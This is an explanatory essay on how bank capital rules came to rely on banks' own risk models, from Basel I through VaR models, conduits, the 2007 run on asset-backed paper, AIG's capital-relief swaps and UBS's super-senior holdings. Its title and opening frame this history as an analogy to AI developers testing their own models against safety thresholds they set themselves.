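# Banks' own risk models in capital rules, and AI developers' self-set safety thresholds

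## How bank capital rules came to rely on banks' own risk models

Bank capital rules set how much of a bank's funding must come from shareholders rather than depositors and other lenders. In 1988 an international committee of supervisors agreed on the first common rules, a short list of percentages that was the same for every bank. From 1996 regulators let large banks replace part of that list with the output of their own statistical models, and in 2004 they extended the option to ordinary lending. Supervisors had to approve the models, but the banks built them, ran them and reported the results, and a lower result meant a lower capital requirement. Companies that develop advanced AI systems now work under a comparable arrangement. They state in published safety frameworks which dangerous abilities would call for stronger safeguards, and they test their own models against those thresholds.

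### What capital is for

Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' equity, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. A bank might have $100 million in assets, funded by $5 million from shareholders and $95 million from depositors and other lenders. If it loses $3 million on bad loans, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If it loses $8 million, the capital is used up and someone other than the shareholders must bear the remaining $3 million.

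Often that somebody is the state, through deposit insurance or a bailout. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), a study of German bank lending, gives the usual reasoning: such safety nets prevent needless runs on banks, but they also encourage banks to take more risk, and to borrow more, than is good for society. Suppose the bank can put everything into a gamble that gains or loses 10 million with equal chance. The gamble gains nothing on average, but the shareholders collect 10 million if it succeeds and lose only their 5 million if it fails, so on average they gain 2.5 million at the expense of whoever covers the rest. A lender with money at stake would charge for that risk or refuse to lend, but an insured depositor has no reason to check. The less capital the shareholders have put in, the better the gamble is for them, so a bank left to itself will tend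 to hold less capital than society would want.

Deciding how much capital to require is harder, because too high a requirement can also do harm by making some sound lending unprofitable, so that banks give it up. Greenspan (1998), in *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, proposed that regulators require roughly as much capital as the market would demand if there were no safety net and everyone were fully informed. By that test, a triple-A standard would be too strict, because very few firms outside the safety net choose it, while a standard that let protected banks take junk-bond risks would be too lax.

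### Basel I and the flat weight for companies

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from the large industrial economies. Its members agree on standards, which each country then writes into its own rules. The committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now usually called Basel I, gave each type of asset a risk weight, the percentage of its value that counts when a bank calculates required capital. A bank multiplies each asset by its weight and adds the results to get its risk-weighted assets (RWA). Its capital ratio is its capital divided by RWA. Basel I set the minimum ratio at 8% from the end of 1992, with at least half of the capital in equity and disclosed reserves.

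For the bank above, the calculation might run as follows.

| Asset | Value (millions of dollars) | Basel I risk weight | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a rich-country government | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to other banks | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Loans to companies | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 52 |

With 5 million of capital, the ratio is 5/52, or 9.6%, and the bank passes because it needs only 4.16 million. Its leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total unweighted exposure, is 5%. The bank can increase its capital ratio without adding capital. If it sells 10 million of company loans and buys government bonds with the proceeds, RWA fall to 42 million, which raises the ratio to 11.9%.

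The Committee admitted that the weights rested on some broad-brush judgements. It also allowed national supervisors to use a 10% weight for certain public-sector claims. Its rules for promises to lend were similarly broad. A commitment with an original maturity of up to one year required no capital, because the Committee considered the risk generally low.

These judgements were bluntest for companies. Every private company carried the 100% weight, so a loan of 100 required 8 of capital whether the borrower was a solid multinational or a firm near failure. Large banks were by then calculating their own "economic capital", the amount needed to keep the chance of insolvency below a chosen level. Greenspan reported that their figures for single corporate loans ranged from less than 1% of the loan to well over 30%.

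In an invented example, a loan of 100 to a very sound company earns 0.5 a year after costs and expected losses. The return on capital is 50% if the bank holds the 1 that its own model indicates, but about 6% if it holds the 8 that regulators require. A loan of 100 to a shaky company earns 3, which is a return of 15% on the model's 20 but 37.5% on the regulatory 8. The rule therefore gives the bank reason to keep the shaky loan and get rid of the sound one, typically by securitisation (pooling loans and selling investors claims on the pool). Greenspan warned that, in the extreme, this "cherry-picking" would leave on the balance sheet only assets for which 8% was too little capital. He also said that regulators would in all likelihood class a bank with 12% capital as well capitalised even if its own analysis showed that it needed 15%.

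Regulatory arbitrage means restructuring an activity so that its capital requirement falls while its risk stays much the same. Greenspan thought this could be useful where the requirement far exceeded the real risk, because it let banks keep safe business that they would have abandoned if it had to earn an adequate return on 8% capital. But he objected that arbitrage took effort and made banks' reported capital ratios less and less meaningful.

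### The 1996 amendment for trading risk

Basel I dealt mainly with the risk that a borrower fails to pay, but a trading desk can lose as much when prices move and nobody defaults. In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed to cover such trading losses with a standardised approach, in which banks apply the same weights, set by the regulator. Banks asked to use the models they already ran for their own purposes, and the Committee agreed, according to its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). These were the first internal models in the capital rules. An internal model is a bank's own statistical model, whose results set the bank's capital requirement once a supervisor has approved the model.

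Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a trading portfolio has only a small, specified probability of exceeding over a specified period. The amendment turned VaR into a capital requirement in four steps.

1. Each day the bank estimates its VaR at 99% for a price move equivalent to ten trading days, using at least one year of past prices. A result of 30 million means that the model puts the chance of a loss above 30 million at 1%. How far above, VaR does not tell.
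2. The bank averages this figure over the past sixty business days and multiplies the average by at least 3.
3. The capital charge is the higher of that product and the previous day's VaR. With a steady VaR of 30 million the charge is 90 million.
4. To fold the charge into the capital ratio, the bank multiplies it by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%, and adds the result to RWA. Here that adds 1,125 million.

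The multiplier drew most of the criticism. Some banks told the Committee that their models were precise enough not to need one. The Committee replied that extreme price moves are more common than the usual bell curve implies, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, that estimates based on end-of-day positions ignore trading during the day, and that models value options and other complex instruments by simplified methods. It also warned that a short observation period that falls within a long calm gives a very low measure of risk.

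The amendment also required a modelled charge for the risk particular to a single security, as opposed to the market as a whole, to be at least half of the standardised charge. Later changes removed this floor, as the Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 24 A* records. Basel III's output floor eventually applied the same idea to the whole balance sheet.

Supervisors used backtesting to check whether a model understated risk. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), a bank compares each day's trading result with the VaR estimated for that day and counts an exception whenever the loss is larger. The test uses one-day VaR because a trading portfolio changes too much over ten days for a fair comparison. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year.

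| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Addition to the multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | none |
| Yellow | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 |

The additions to the multiplier follow from a rough calculation. Five exceptions in 250 days mean the model covered 98% of days instead of 99%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so a multiplier of 3 has to rise to about 3.4 to compensate.

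The Committee used three zones because no single cut-off works well. A perfectly accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. A model that really covers only 98% of days has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone, and one that covers 97% still has a 12.8% chance. These errors matter because, under a normal distribution, the correct 99% figure is nearly a quarter larger than the 97% one. In the yellow zone, the supervisor was to presume a higher multiplier unless the bank could show that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was to be automatic in all but the most extraordinary circumstances. One strength of this design is that it put the burden of proof on the bank. But the schedule ignores the size of exceptions, which supervisors could only weigh separately. A year of quiet markets will also put even a poor model in the green zone.

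### The case for banks' own models

The US regulators went further than the Committee. Their joint rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), required banks with significant trading to use their own VaR models from January 1998, with no option to choose the standardised approach. Most of those who commented on the proposal thought models were more accurate than standard weights and that the approach would push banks to keep improving them. They disliked the constraints, and many wanted a multiplier of 1. But the banks' support does not seem to have been simply a bid for lower capital, since a few commenters expected the models approach to cost them more than the standardised one.

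In 1998 Greenspan made the argument for lending as well as trading. The large banks had data on their own borrowers and had built tools to estimate the distribution of losses, which they used to decide where to put their shareholders' money. Regulators who ignored these data and tools would be worse equipped to measure risk than the banks they supervised. He thought more layers of arbitrary rules would be counterproductive. If the requirement on each loan followed its risk, the sound loan in the example above would need 1 of capital and the shaky one 20, so the bank would gain nothing by selling the first and keeping the second. A bank would also benefit from investing in better risk measurement, whereas under a flat weight the requirement was 8% however well it measured risk.

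Greenspan was cautious about timing and said that a full system built on credit models could take very substantial time and effort. That same day, two Federal Reserve economists, David Jones and John Mingo, had set out their doubts about the reliability of the credit models then in use. Defaults are rare and loans last for years, so a supervisor checking a credit model has far fewer than 250 new observations a year to work with.

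A deeper objection applies even if the statistics are good. Banks ran the models that impressed regulators in the 1990s for their own purposes, and no capital requirement depended on the results. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, argue that the praise for using banks' information overlooked the economists Charles Goodhart and Robert Lucas, who had warned that measures and behaviour change once policy depends on them. A bank that gains from a low risk estimate may stop producing the estimates that made its model useful to regulators. Behn and colleagues accept that a risk-sensitive rule would be better if supervisors could see and enforce everything. Where they cannot, a coarse rule may do better because banks have less to manipulate. Neither side could settle this in 1998 because no bank had yet used its own model to set its required capital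 for loans.

### Basel II

The Basel Committee published its first proposals for Basel II in June 1999 and the agreed text, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, in 2004. Basel II has three "pillars". Pillar one sets the minimum capital requirement, still 8% of risk-weighted assets. Under pillar two, supervisors review how each bank assesses its own capital needs and expect it to hold more than the minimum. Pillar three requires banks to disclose their risks and capital so that investors can judge them too.

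The main change came in pillar one. A bank could stay with a standardised approach or apply to use the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), in which the bank estimates inputs such as the chance that a borrower defaults and the regulator supplies the formula. The Committee set many minimum standards for the estimates and left approval to national supervisors. It wanted total capital in the system to stay broadly the same, but it also wanted to encourage banks to adopt the more advanced methods by offering the prospect of a lower requirement. The Committee also noted that countries might add a leverage ratio, partly because any measure of risk could be wrong.

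### Which rules applied in 2007

Basel II took effect only as countries adopted it, which they did at different speeds. The Committee planned to have most of it ready at the end of 2006 and the most advanced approaches a year later. Germany introduced it in 2007. According to Behn and colleagues, only the largest banks there adopted the model-based approach, one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved each model. By September 2006, US regulators had published only a proposal. Even later, a US bank adopting the model-based rules had to go through a "parallel run", in which it calculated its capital requirements under both the old and new rules while the old ones remained binding. Plosser and Santos include banks at this stage in their data from 2010 to 2013.

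| Firms | Capital for loans in 2007 | Capital for trading positions in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| US commercial banks | Basel I, which US regulators adopted in 1989 | Own VaR models, compulsory since January 1998 for banks with significant trading |
| European banks | Basel I giving way to Basel II: most approaches from the start of 2007, the most advanced from the start of 2008 | The 1996 amendment, due in force by the end of 1997: own VaR models or the standardised approach |
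| US investment banks | A separate voluntary programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, 2004 to 2008 | The same programme |

These dates are evidence against the common claim that Basel II caused the financial crisis by letting banks choose their own capital. US commercial banks built up their mortgage exposures before 2007 under Basel I, which used risk weights set by regulators. The largest European banks were only starting to switch to Basel II in the year when the losses on US mortgages came to light, and they had already bought the assets by then. Expectations of the new rules may have influenced some decisions, but the rules could not have lowered capital requirements before they took effect.

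By 2007, banks' own VaR models had been used for almost a decade to set capital requirements for trading books, including securities that a bank held for trading, so the same dates do not rule out internal models in general as a cause. Basel I may also have contributed, because its flat risk weights and lack of a capital requirement for short-term commitments gave banks good reason to move assets off the balance sheet, even without an internal credit model.

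## Bank-sponsored vehicles that held assets off the balance sheet, to 2007

Large banks made heavy use of Basel I's exemption for short-term commitments. They set up separate companies, called conduits, to hold assets, and promised to provide cash if the conduits could not borrow elsewhere. By July 2007 conduits owed investors about $1.3 trillion. The banks had kept most of the risk but held little capital against it. They were exploiting percentages set by regulators rather than their own risk models.

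### How a conduit works

A conduit is a shell company whose only business is to hold financial assets. It buys loans, unpaid customer invoices or securities, most of them rated AAA or of similar quality, and typically holds them for three to five years. It pays for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP), short-term debt secured on the assets and usually due within 30 days. It must keep selling new paper to repay the old for as long as it holds the assets. The main buyers of ABCP are money market funds, which invest savers' cash in very safe short-term debt.

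If investors stop buying, the conduit has to find the money at once or sell its assets at whatever price it can get. The bank that set it up, called the sponsor, therefore guarantees the paper in return for a fee or the conduit's profits. Without a guarantee, the paper would not get the top credit rating that money market funds legally need. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) distinguishes four kinds of guarantee.

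| Guarantee | When the sponsor must pay | Paper outstanding, January 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Whenever paper falls due, whatever the assets are worth | $160 billion (13%) |
| Liquidity | When paper falls due, unless the assets are in default | $753 billion (61%) |
| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit may first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | $231 billion (19%) |
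| Structured investment vehicle (SIV) | As for liquidity, but the vehicle also has longer-term debt that no one guarantees | $93 billion (7%) |

The guarantee usually covered only about a quarter of an SIV's debts. SIVs also owed about $400 billion in longer-term notes, which are not in the table.

A liquidity guarantee formally leaves investors with the risk that the assets default, but sponsors defined default so that investors almost never bore that loss. For rated assets, default usually meant a downgrade below investment grade, and for unrated assets it meant that late payments had passed a set level. Both measures changed slowly, while half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days. Investors who expected losses could therefore let their paper mature and collect their money from the sponsor before the assets met the definition of default.

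### The capital charge on $10 billion of assets

For a guarantee, the bank multiplies the amount by a conversion factor, the share treated as already lent. It then applies the risk weight and the 8% minimum as usual. The conversion factors below come from *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), a joint rule of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and three other US bank regulators. The assets are worth $10 billion and have a risk weight of 100%.

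| Where the assets are | Conversion factor | Capital before the 2004 rule | Capital after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | none | $800 million | $800 million |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $800 million | $800 million |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee of over one year | 50% | $400 million | $400 million |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee of up to one year | 0%, then 10% | nothing | $80 million |

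The bank stands to lose nearly the same amount in the second and fourth rows, but the capital charge is at least 90% lower in the fourth. The difference between the last two rows gave sponsors good reason to write guarantees for a year or less and renew them.

Real conduits saved slightly less capital, because most also had a credit guarantee on 5% to 10% of their assets. A sponsor whose guarantee covered 10% needed $80 million of capital before the rule and $152 million afterwards. For AAA securities, to which US rules gave a 20% weight, every figure in the table falls by four fifths. The bank would need $160 million of capital if it held the securities on its balance sheet, and $16 million under the new rule for a short-term liquidity guarantee.

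### The 2004 rule

An accounting rule nearly closed the gap in 2003. Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, had hidden debts in similar vehicles. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, responded by requiring whoever bears most of a vehicle's risks or rewards to include it in their own accounts. Many conduits would have moved onto their sponsors' balance sheets, and the sponsors would have had to hold full capital against them.

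Bank regulators prevented this by letting sponsors exclude the assets from their risk-weighted assets, temporarily from October 2003 and then permanently under a rule that the Federal Reserve (2004) and other regulators announced in July 2004. They argued that a sponsor's risk was usually limited to the guarantees it had given, and that the companies selling assets to a conduit often provided a cushion against losses.

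Yet the regulators also recognised that liquidity guarantees carried credit risk, since a conduit might use one to hand assets to its sponsor at the first sign of trouble. They first proposed a conversion factor of 20%. In seven of the thirteen letters they received, commenters called this too high because past losses had been low. *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules*, an article in the trade publication Asset Securitization Report, mentions pressure for 7%. The regulators chose 10%, partly because their examinations suggested that the resulting charge was closer to the capital banks set aside internally. The banks' own estimates thus influenced the percentage, but it was fixed, so no bank could change it by changing its model.

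The regulators refused to leave two other matters to banks. A guarantee qualified for the low factor only if it could not be used to pay for badly overdue assets. Some commenters wanted each bank to write its own test of asset quality, under supervisory oversight. The regulators thought such tests would be complex, burdensome and inconsistent between banks, so they set a single limit of 90 days overdue, with an exception for government-guaranteed assets. They also stopped banks from holding these guarantees in the trading book and using their own value-at-risk models to calculate the capital charge, partly to limit arbitrage.

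Banks' own judgements played a small part. Some sponsors could use internal ratings to choose the risk weight for a guarantee, but the capital saving came from the conversion factor. Acharya and colleagues also cite industry reports that large US investment banks, which used internal models to calculate capital requirements, sold guarantees to some sponsors that were not banks. Those models distinguished less between credit and liquidity guarantees.

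US banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, and the 2004 rule gave them no relief from it for conduits on their balance sheets. They avoided this by selling "expected loss notes". The buyer took on the small loss that past default rates implied, and the sponsor still bore any loss beyond that. This was enough for the sponsor to keep the conduit off its balance sheet. One estimate put these notes at 0.1% of conduit assets, or $10 million for the conduit in the example. In its 2003 filing, Citibank reported that it had restructured two large conduits and had less than $1 billion of conduit assets left on its balance sheet.

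In Europe, international accounting standards required banks to include conduits in their accounts, but most regulators ignored this when they calculated capital requirements. They required no capital against liquidity guarantees until Basel II, whose standardised approach introduced a 20% conversion factor. Some European banks had already adopted Basel II when the crisis began.

### Who used the guarantees

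Acharya and colleagues collected reports by the rating agency Moody's on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009, covering nearly the whole market. At the start of 2007 there were 301 conduits, and commercial banks sponsored 74% of their commercial paper. Commercial banks faced the strictest capital rules and relied mainly on liquidity guarantees, which other sponsors were much less likely to use.

The timing also fits. ABCP stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started again in late 2004. Between September 2004 and July 2007, commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper grew from $500 billion to $900 billion, while other kinds of sponsor did not increase their use of such guarantees. The 2004 rule raised the charge from nothing to a tenth of the full amount, but it also removed the threat of a full charge. Securitisation in general was booming in those years, so the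 rule cannot account for all of the growth.

The researchers then asked whether banks that were short of capital made more use of conduits. They measured capital by the leverage ratio, because a bank that uses conduits to lower its risk-weighted assets will look well capitalised on the usual regulatory ratio. Across 126 US and European banks between 2000 and 2006, a rise of 2.6 percentage points in the leverage ratio was associated with a fall in liquidity-guaranteed paper equal to 10.4% of the bank's equity. On average, banks had such paper equal to 25.2% of their equity. With the regulatory ratio, the link was weaker and not statistically significant.

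Part of this result may be arithmetic, since equity enters both measures. If a bank's equity shrinks, its leverage ratio falls and its conduits grow relative to equity, even if the conduits have not changed. The same arithmetic should also link the leverage ratio to credit-guaranteed paper, whose guarantees saved no capital. The researchers found no significant link there, but credit-guaranteed paper averaged only 1.8% of equity, too little for a precise estimate.

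Spain and Portugal required as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits, as one would expect if the capital saving was decisive. But two countries are a small sample, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### The run of 2007

IKB, a bank in Düsseldorf that mainly served medium-sized German companies, launched a conduit called Rhineland Funding in 2002. According to IKB's *Restated Annual Report 2006/2007* (2008), the conduit held €12.7 billion of investments in March 2007, and 99.8% of them were investment grade. IKB, which had €1.2 billion of equity, had promised the conduit €8.1 billion in liquidity support. If IKB had held €8.1 billion of assets on its balance sheet at a 100% risk weight, it would have needed about €650 million of capital for them, more than half of its equity.

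By mid-July 2007 rating agencies were reviewing securities backed by subprime mortgages, loans to Americans with weak credit records. Rhineland Funding held a large share of these securities. On 20 July IKB issued a press release that dealt only with the risks on its own balance sheet. IKB later explained that it had not thought the whole ABCP market could collapse. The last serious disruption, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had lasted a few days.

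On 27 July other banks froze IKB's credit lines because they expected the conduit to call on IKB's guarantee. The financial regulator threatened to close IKB, according to *Germany*, a Yale New Bagehot Project case study of the rescue. KfW, a state-owned development bank and IKB's largest shareholder, took over the €8.1 billion commitment. In its announcement of 30 July, IKB (2007) said that few of the underlying loans had defaulted. This did not help IKB, because a liquidity guarantee released the sponsor only if the assets were in default, and investors had withdrawn well before then. The rescue, which also covered losses on IKB's own balance sheet, cost German taxpayers €9.6 billion.

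The run spread on 9 August, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that had invested in mortgage securities. Within a day the interest rate on overnight ABCP rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the US central bank's target rate. On 17 August Sachsen LB, a German state bank whose conduits owed almost ten times its core capital, needed a bailout. By December the amount of ABCP outstanding had fallen to $833 billion.

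Acharya and colleagues compared the four months before and after 9 August. SIVs and conduits with extendible notes lost roughly half their paper relative to conduits with liquidity guarantees. This gap remained after they controlled for the type of assets and sponsor, although the differences in interest rates became less clear. They found no significant difference between credit and liquidity guarantees. Investors treated the two as equally safe, although regulators required at least ten times as much capital for credit guarantees as for liquidity guarantees.

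No conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted by the end of 2008. Among those with weaker guarantees, 7.4% of the paper with extendible notes and 16.6% of SIV paper defaulted. Overall, investors got their money back on 97.5% of the paper. The researchers estimated that sponsors would lose $68 billion if conduit assets lost 5% of their value and $204 billion if they lost 15%, while investors would lose less than $6 billion in either case. These estimates use assumed loss rates because few sponsors published their actual losses.

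Share prices provide similar evidence. Between 8 and 10 August 2007, shares in a bank whose conduits owed as much as the bank's equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a similar bank with no conduits. From January to July, there was no significant link between conduit debt and share performance.

Citigroup's SIVs had weaker guarantees, but the bank still ended up with their assets. It managed seven SIVs, which together held $87 billion in August 2007. When they could no longer sell their commercial paper, Citigroup had to buy $10 billion of it, according to the trade report *Citi bails out struggling SIVs*. Their remaining notes had an average of only 10.1 months to run, according to a fact sheet Citigroup (2007) published that December. By then the SIVs had sold assets and held $49 billion, which Citigroup took onto its balance sheet. Accountancy Age's *Citi brings $49bn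 SIVs on balance sheet* calls this "something of a u-turn" because the bank had earlier insisted it would not do so.

In the same month, Citigroup took on another $25 billion of assets from conduits that had the right to sell their commercial paper to the bank, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures* (2008). A capital charge based only on written guarantees would not have covered some of the assets that Citigroup eventually took back.

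### Other explanations

Banks' wish for cheap funding is the simplest alternative explanation, but it does not show why they needed a separate company, because a bank can also borrow short-term on its own balance sheet. Short-term paper did cost less than long-term debt, and IKB itself cites this benefit.

Acharya and colleagues estimated whether conduits would have been profitable without the capital saving. Using figures from Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon, they put the profit at about 0.10% of assets a year. Holding 8% in equity would have cost 0.40%, assuming shareholders expected a return five percentage points above the risk-free interest rate. On that estimate, a conduit with full capital would have lost 0.30% a year.

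The calculation assumes a 100% risk weight. At the 20% weight US rules gave AAA securities, equity would have cost only 0.08%, and the conduit would still have made a small profit. The argument is therefore much stronger for conduits that held ordinary loans than for those that held top-rated securities.

Demand for safe short-term investments also helps explain how the market for asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) grew so large. In mid-2007 there was more ABCP outstanding than US Treasury bills. This demand explains why the paper carried guarantees, since money market funds would not have bought it without them. Investors were content with either a credit or a liquidity guarantee, so their demand does not explain why banks chose one over the other.

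The best defence of the low charge is that many of the liquidity guarantees did cover only liquidity. About a third of the commercial paper was issued by conduits that mainly held receivables, such as customers' unpaid invoices. Customers do not always pay by the day the conduit's debt falls due, and a guarantee that covers the gap carries little credit risk. These conduits kept more of their funding during the run than those holding securities. However, the OCC and its fellow regulators believed in 2004 that sponsors buying rated assets under these guarantees mostly paid more than the market price, which the regulators regarded as a form of credit protection. Banks sponsoring conduits like Rhineland Funding had promised more than liquidity support.

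Banks may also have misjudged the risk. In an earlier version of their study, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2010) acknowledge that managers may have overlooked it because of poor risk management, weak oversight or a focus on short-term results. IKB fits this account well, since its auditors found that it had relied mainly on good ratings and had not kept analysing each security after buying it. But a bank can want to save capital and also underestimate its risk, and a full capital charge would have made that mistake more expensive from the start.

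Arbitrage best explains why banks chose this form of guarantee, but it doesn't show how large the market would have been under stricter rules. Under an 8% capital requirement, the 30 largest sponsors would have needed an extra $69 billion of capital, or 6.1% of what they had. Sachsen LB would have needed 80% of its capital to meet the requirement. The requirement would probably have discouraged banks from setting up many of the conduits, though it would not have covered every loss.

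### How the rules changed

IKB restated its accounts in February 2008 to include Rhineland Funding, which was the main reason its total assets for March 2007 rose by €11.5 billion. The general rules changed in June 2009, when the FASB replaced the test that expected loss notes had satisfied. From 2010 a US sponsor had to include a vehicle in its accounts if it controlled the vehicle's main activities and stood to bear significant losses or receive significant benefits, even if it had sold off a small part of the expected loss.

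In January 2010 US regulators ended the exclusion they had made permanent in 2004 and gave banks up to a year to make the transition. If the sponsor now had to consolidate the conduit in the example, the charge rose from $80 million to the full $800 million.

For vehicles that stayed off the balance sheet, the Basel Committee had already raised Basel II's standardised conversion factor for short-term liquidity guarantees on securitised assets from 20% to 50% in July 2009. This matched the factor for longer guarantees, so shortening a guarantee no longer reduced the capital charge. Under Basel III, banks must also hold enough cash and easily sold assets to repay all conduit paper that falls due within 30 days. This requirement addresses the risk that nobody will buy the next batch of paper, which IKB had ruled out.

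## Securities and swaps bought to lower risk weights

Before 2007, banks also reduced their capital requirements without using conduits. They exchanged loans for securities with lower risk weights and paid other companies to cover losses on loans they kept, both on a large scale. At UBS, the largest Swiss bank, an internal model also helped keep the requirement low, which internal models had not done for conduits.

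### How mortgages became AAA securities

A bank that securitises $1 billion of mortgages sells them to a shell company, which pays for them by issuing securities in layers, or tranches. Each layer takes losses only after the layers below it have lost everything. The invented example below shows who bears the loss if borrowers fail to repay $30 million, $75 million or $250 million.

| Layer | Size (millions of dollars) | Share of a loss of 30 | Share of a loss of 75 | Share of a loss of 250 |
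|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 800 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| AA and A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| BBB | 50 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Unrated | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

Investors in the top layer lose nothing until losses exceed $200 million, a fifth of the pool. Rating agencies considered losses that large so unlikely that they gave such layers their top rating, even when none of the mortgages would have earned it on its own.

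US bank regulators tied risk weights to these ratings in a rule that took effect in January 2002. Tranches rated AAA or AA had a weight of 20%, those rated A had 50% and those rated BBB had 100%. Most home mortgages kept their 50% weight, so a bank with $1 billion of them needed $40 million of capital (8% of $500 million). If it sold them and bought $1 billion of AAA tranches, it needed $16 million (8% of $200 million). With the original $40 million, it could have held $2.5 billion of AAA tranches.

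The lower weight was reasonable in itself. In the example, a loss of $75 million costs the owner of the whole pool $75 million and the owner of the top layer nothing. The rule also generally required a bank that kept the unrated bottom layer of its own securitisation to hold a dollar of capital for every dollar of that layer.

The case for a low weight was much weaker when the securities were made from other securities. Many of the collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) that caused trouble in 2007 held the lower-rated layers of many mortgage pools, and were then divided into layers of their own. Suppose a CDO holds only BBB layers like the one in the table, which absorb losses between 5% and 10% of their pools, and that its own top layer makes up 60% of the total. If only a few pools have heavy losses, the CDO's lower layers absorb them. But if house prices fall everywhere and every pool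 loses 7%, each BBB layer loses two fifths of its value. This wipes out the CDO's lower layers but leaves its top layer intact. If every pool loses 10%, all the BBB layers are worthless, and so is the CDO's top layer.

The agencies rated these top layers AAA too, which gave them the same 20% weight as the simpler kind. The Basel Committee doubled the standardised weight to 40% for AAA securities backed by other securitisations, but only in July 2009.

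### The swaps that AIG sold to European banks

A credit default swap works much like insurance on debt. One party pays a regular fee, and the other covers specified losses if borrowers default. AIG, a US insurance group, sold these swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, mostly on the safest layer of a portfolio. Bankers call this layer "super senior" because it ranks above another layer that is already AAA or of similar quality. AIG negotiated how large losses had to be before it paid, and aimed to make any payment unlikely even in a severe recession.

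European banks bought the swaps to cover loans they had made and meant to keep. Under Basel I, a bank with €1 billion of company loans needed €80 million of capital. The bank could buy protection against losses beyond the first €250 million. Basel I let it replace a borrower's risk weight with the guarantor's, which was 20% if the guarantor was another bank, and AIG owned a French bank, Banque AIG, that could fill that role. The protected €750 million then needed €12 million of capital. If the other €250 million kept its 100% weight, it needed €20 million, so the total fell from €80 million to €32 million. But the bank still bore every loss it could reasonably expect, because a diversified portfolio of company loans hardly ever loses a quarter of its value.

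AIG was open about the purpose. Its 2007 annual report (*Form 10-K*) gives these figures for the super-senior swaps at the end of that year.

| Debts covered | Amount covered (billions of dollars) | Unrealised loss (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 230 | none |
| Prime home mortgages | 149 | none |
| Corporate debt and securities backed by company loans | 70 | 226 |
| CDOs backed by several kinds of asset | 78 | 11,246 |
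| Total | 527 | 11,472 |

The first two rows add up to $379 billion, or 72% of the total. AIG said it wrote these swaps to give mainly European institutions "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation". AIG's *Conference Call Credit Presentation Financial Results for the Year* lists 58 such deals on company loans and 35 on European mortgages. Its gross and net amounts imply that AIG would have paid nothing until losses exceeded about 25% of the company loans, or 18% of the mortgages.

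AIG expected banks to cancel most of these swaps within 12 to 18 months, as they adopted models that complied with Basel II. A bank whose own model set a low capital requirement for sound loans no longer needed AIG's protection. If the new models' results were accurate, the cancellations fit Greenspan's view that some arbitrage merely corrected a requirement that was too high for safe business. Otherwise, banks were getting unjustified relief from their own models instead of paying AIG for it. At the end of March 2009, AIG still had $192.6 billion of the swaps outstanding, about half of the 2007 amount.

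These swaps did not cause AIG's collapse. Nearly all of its 2007 loss on super-senior swaps came from the $78 billion written on CDOs, of which $61.4 billion covered pools with some exposure to subprime mortgages. Many of the contracts required AIG to post collateral as the CDOs lost value. AIG reported that collateral calls on the CDO swaps totalled $16.1 billion by 31 July 2008. The US government eventually provided about $130 billion of help and committed up to $182 billion (*AIG Statement Summary*, 2010).

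The capital-relief swaps also made the capital ratios of European banks depend on AIG's survival. If AIG had failed, the bank in the example would have needed its full €80 million again, in the middle of a crisis.

### UBS and the missing $50 billion

UBS's investment bank created CDOs and sold their lower layers to investors. The super-senior layers were harder to sell because they paid very little interest, so UBS kept them. It held about $50 billion of super-senior layers just before the crisis, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the summary of an official investigation. UBS had bought $20.8 billion of these from others, according to its report to shareholders, which Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

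UBS held the securities in its trading book, where its own VaR model set the capital requirement under rules that followed the 1996 amendment. The prices of AAA securities had been stable, so a model based on past prices showed little risk. Suppose such a model estimated the 99% ten-day loss at 0.1% of the position. The VaR on $1 billion would be $1 million, and the capital charge would be $3 million after the multiplier of 3, excluding the separate charge for risk specific to a single security. A bank that held the same securities outside its trading book at a 20% risk weight would have needed $16 million in capital. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission confirmed that UBS's positions needed only a small amount of capital because of their ratings, and said this was in line with international practice.

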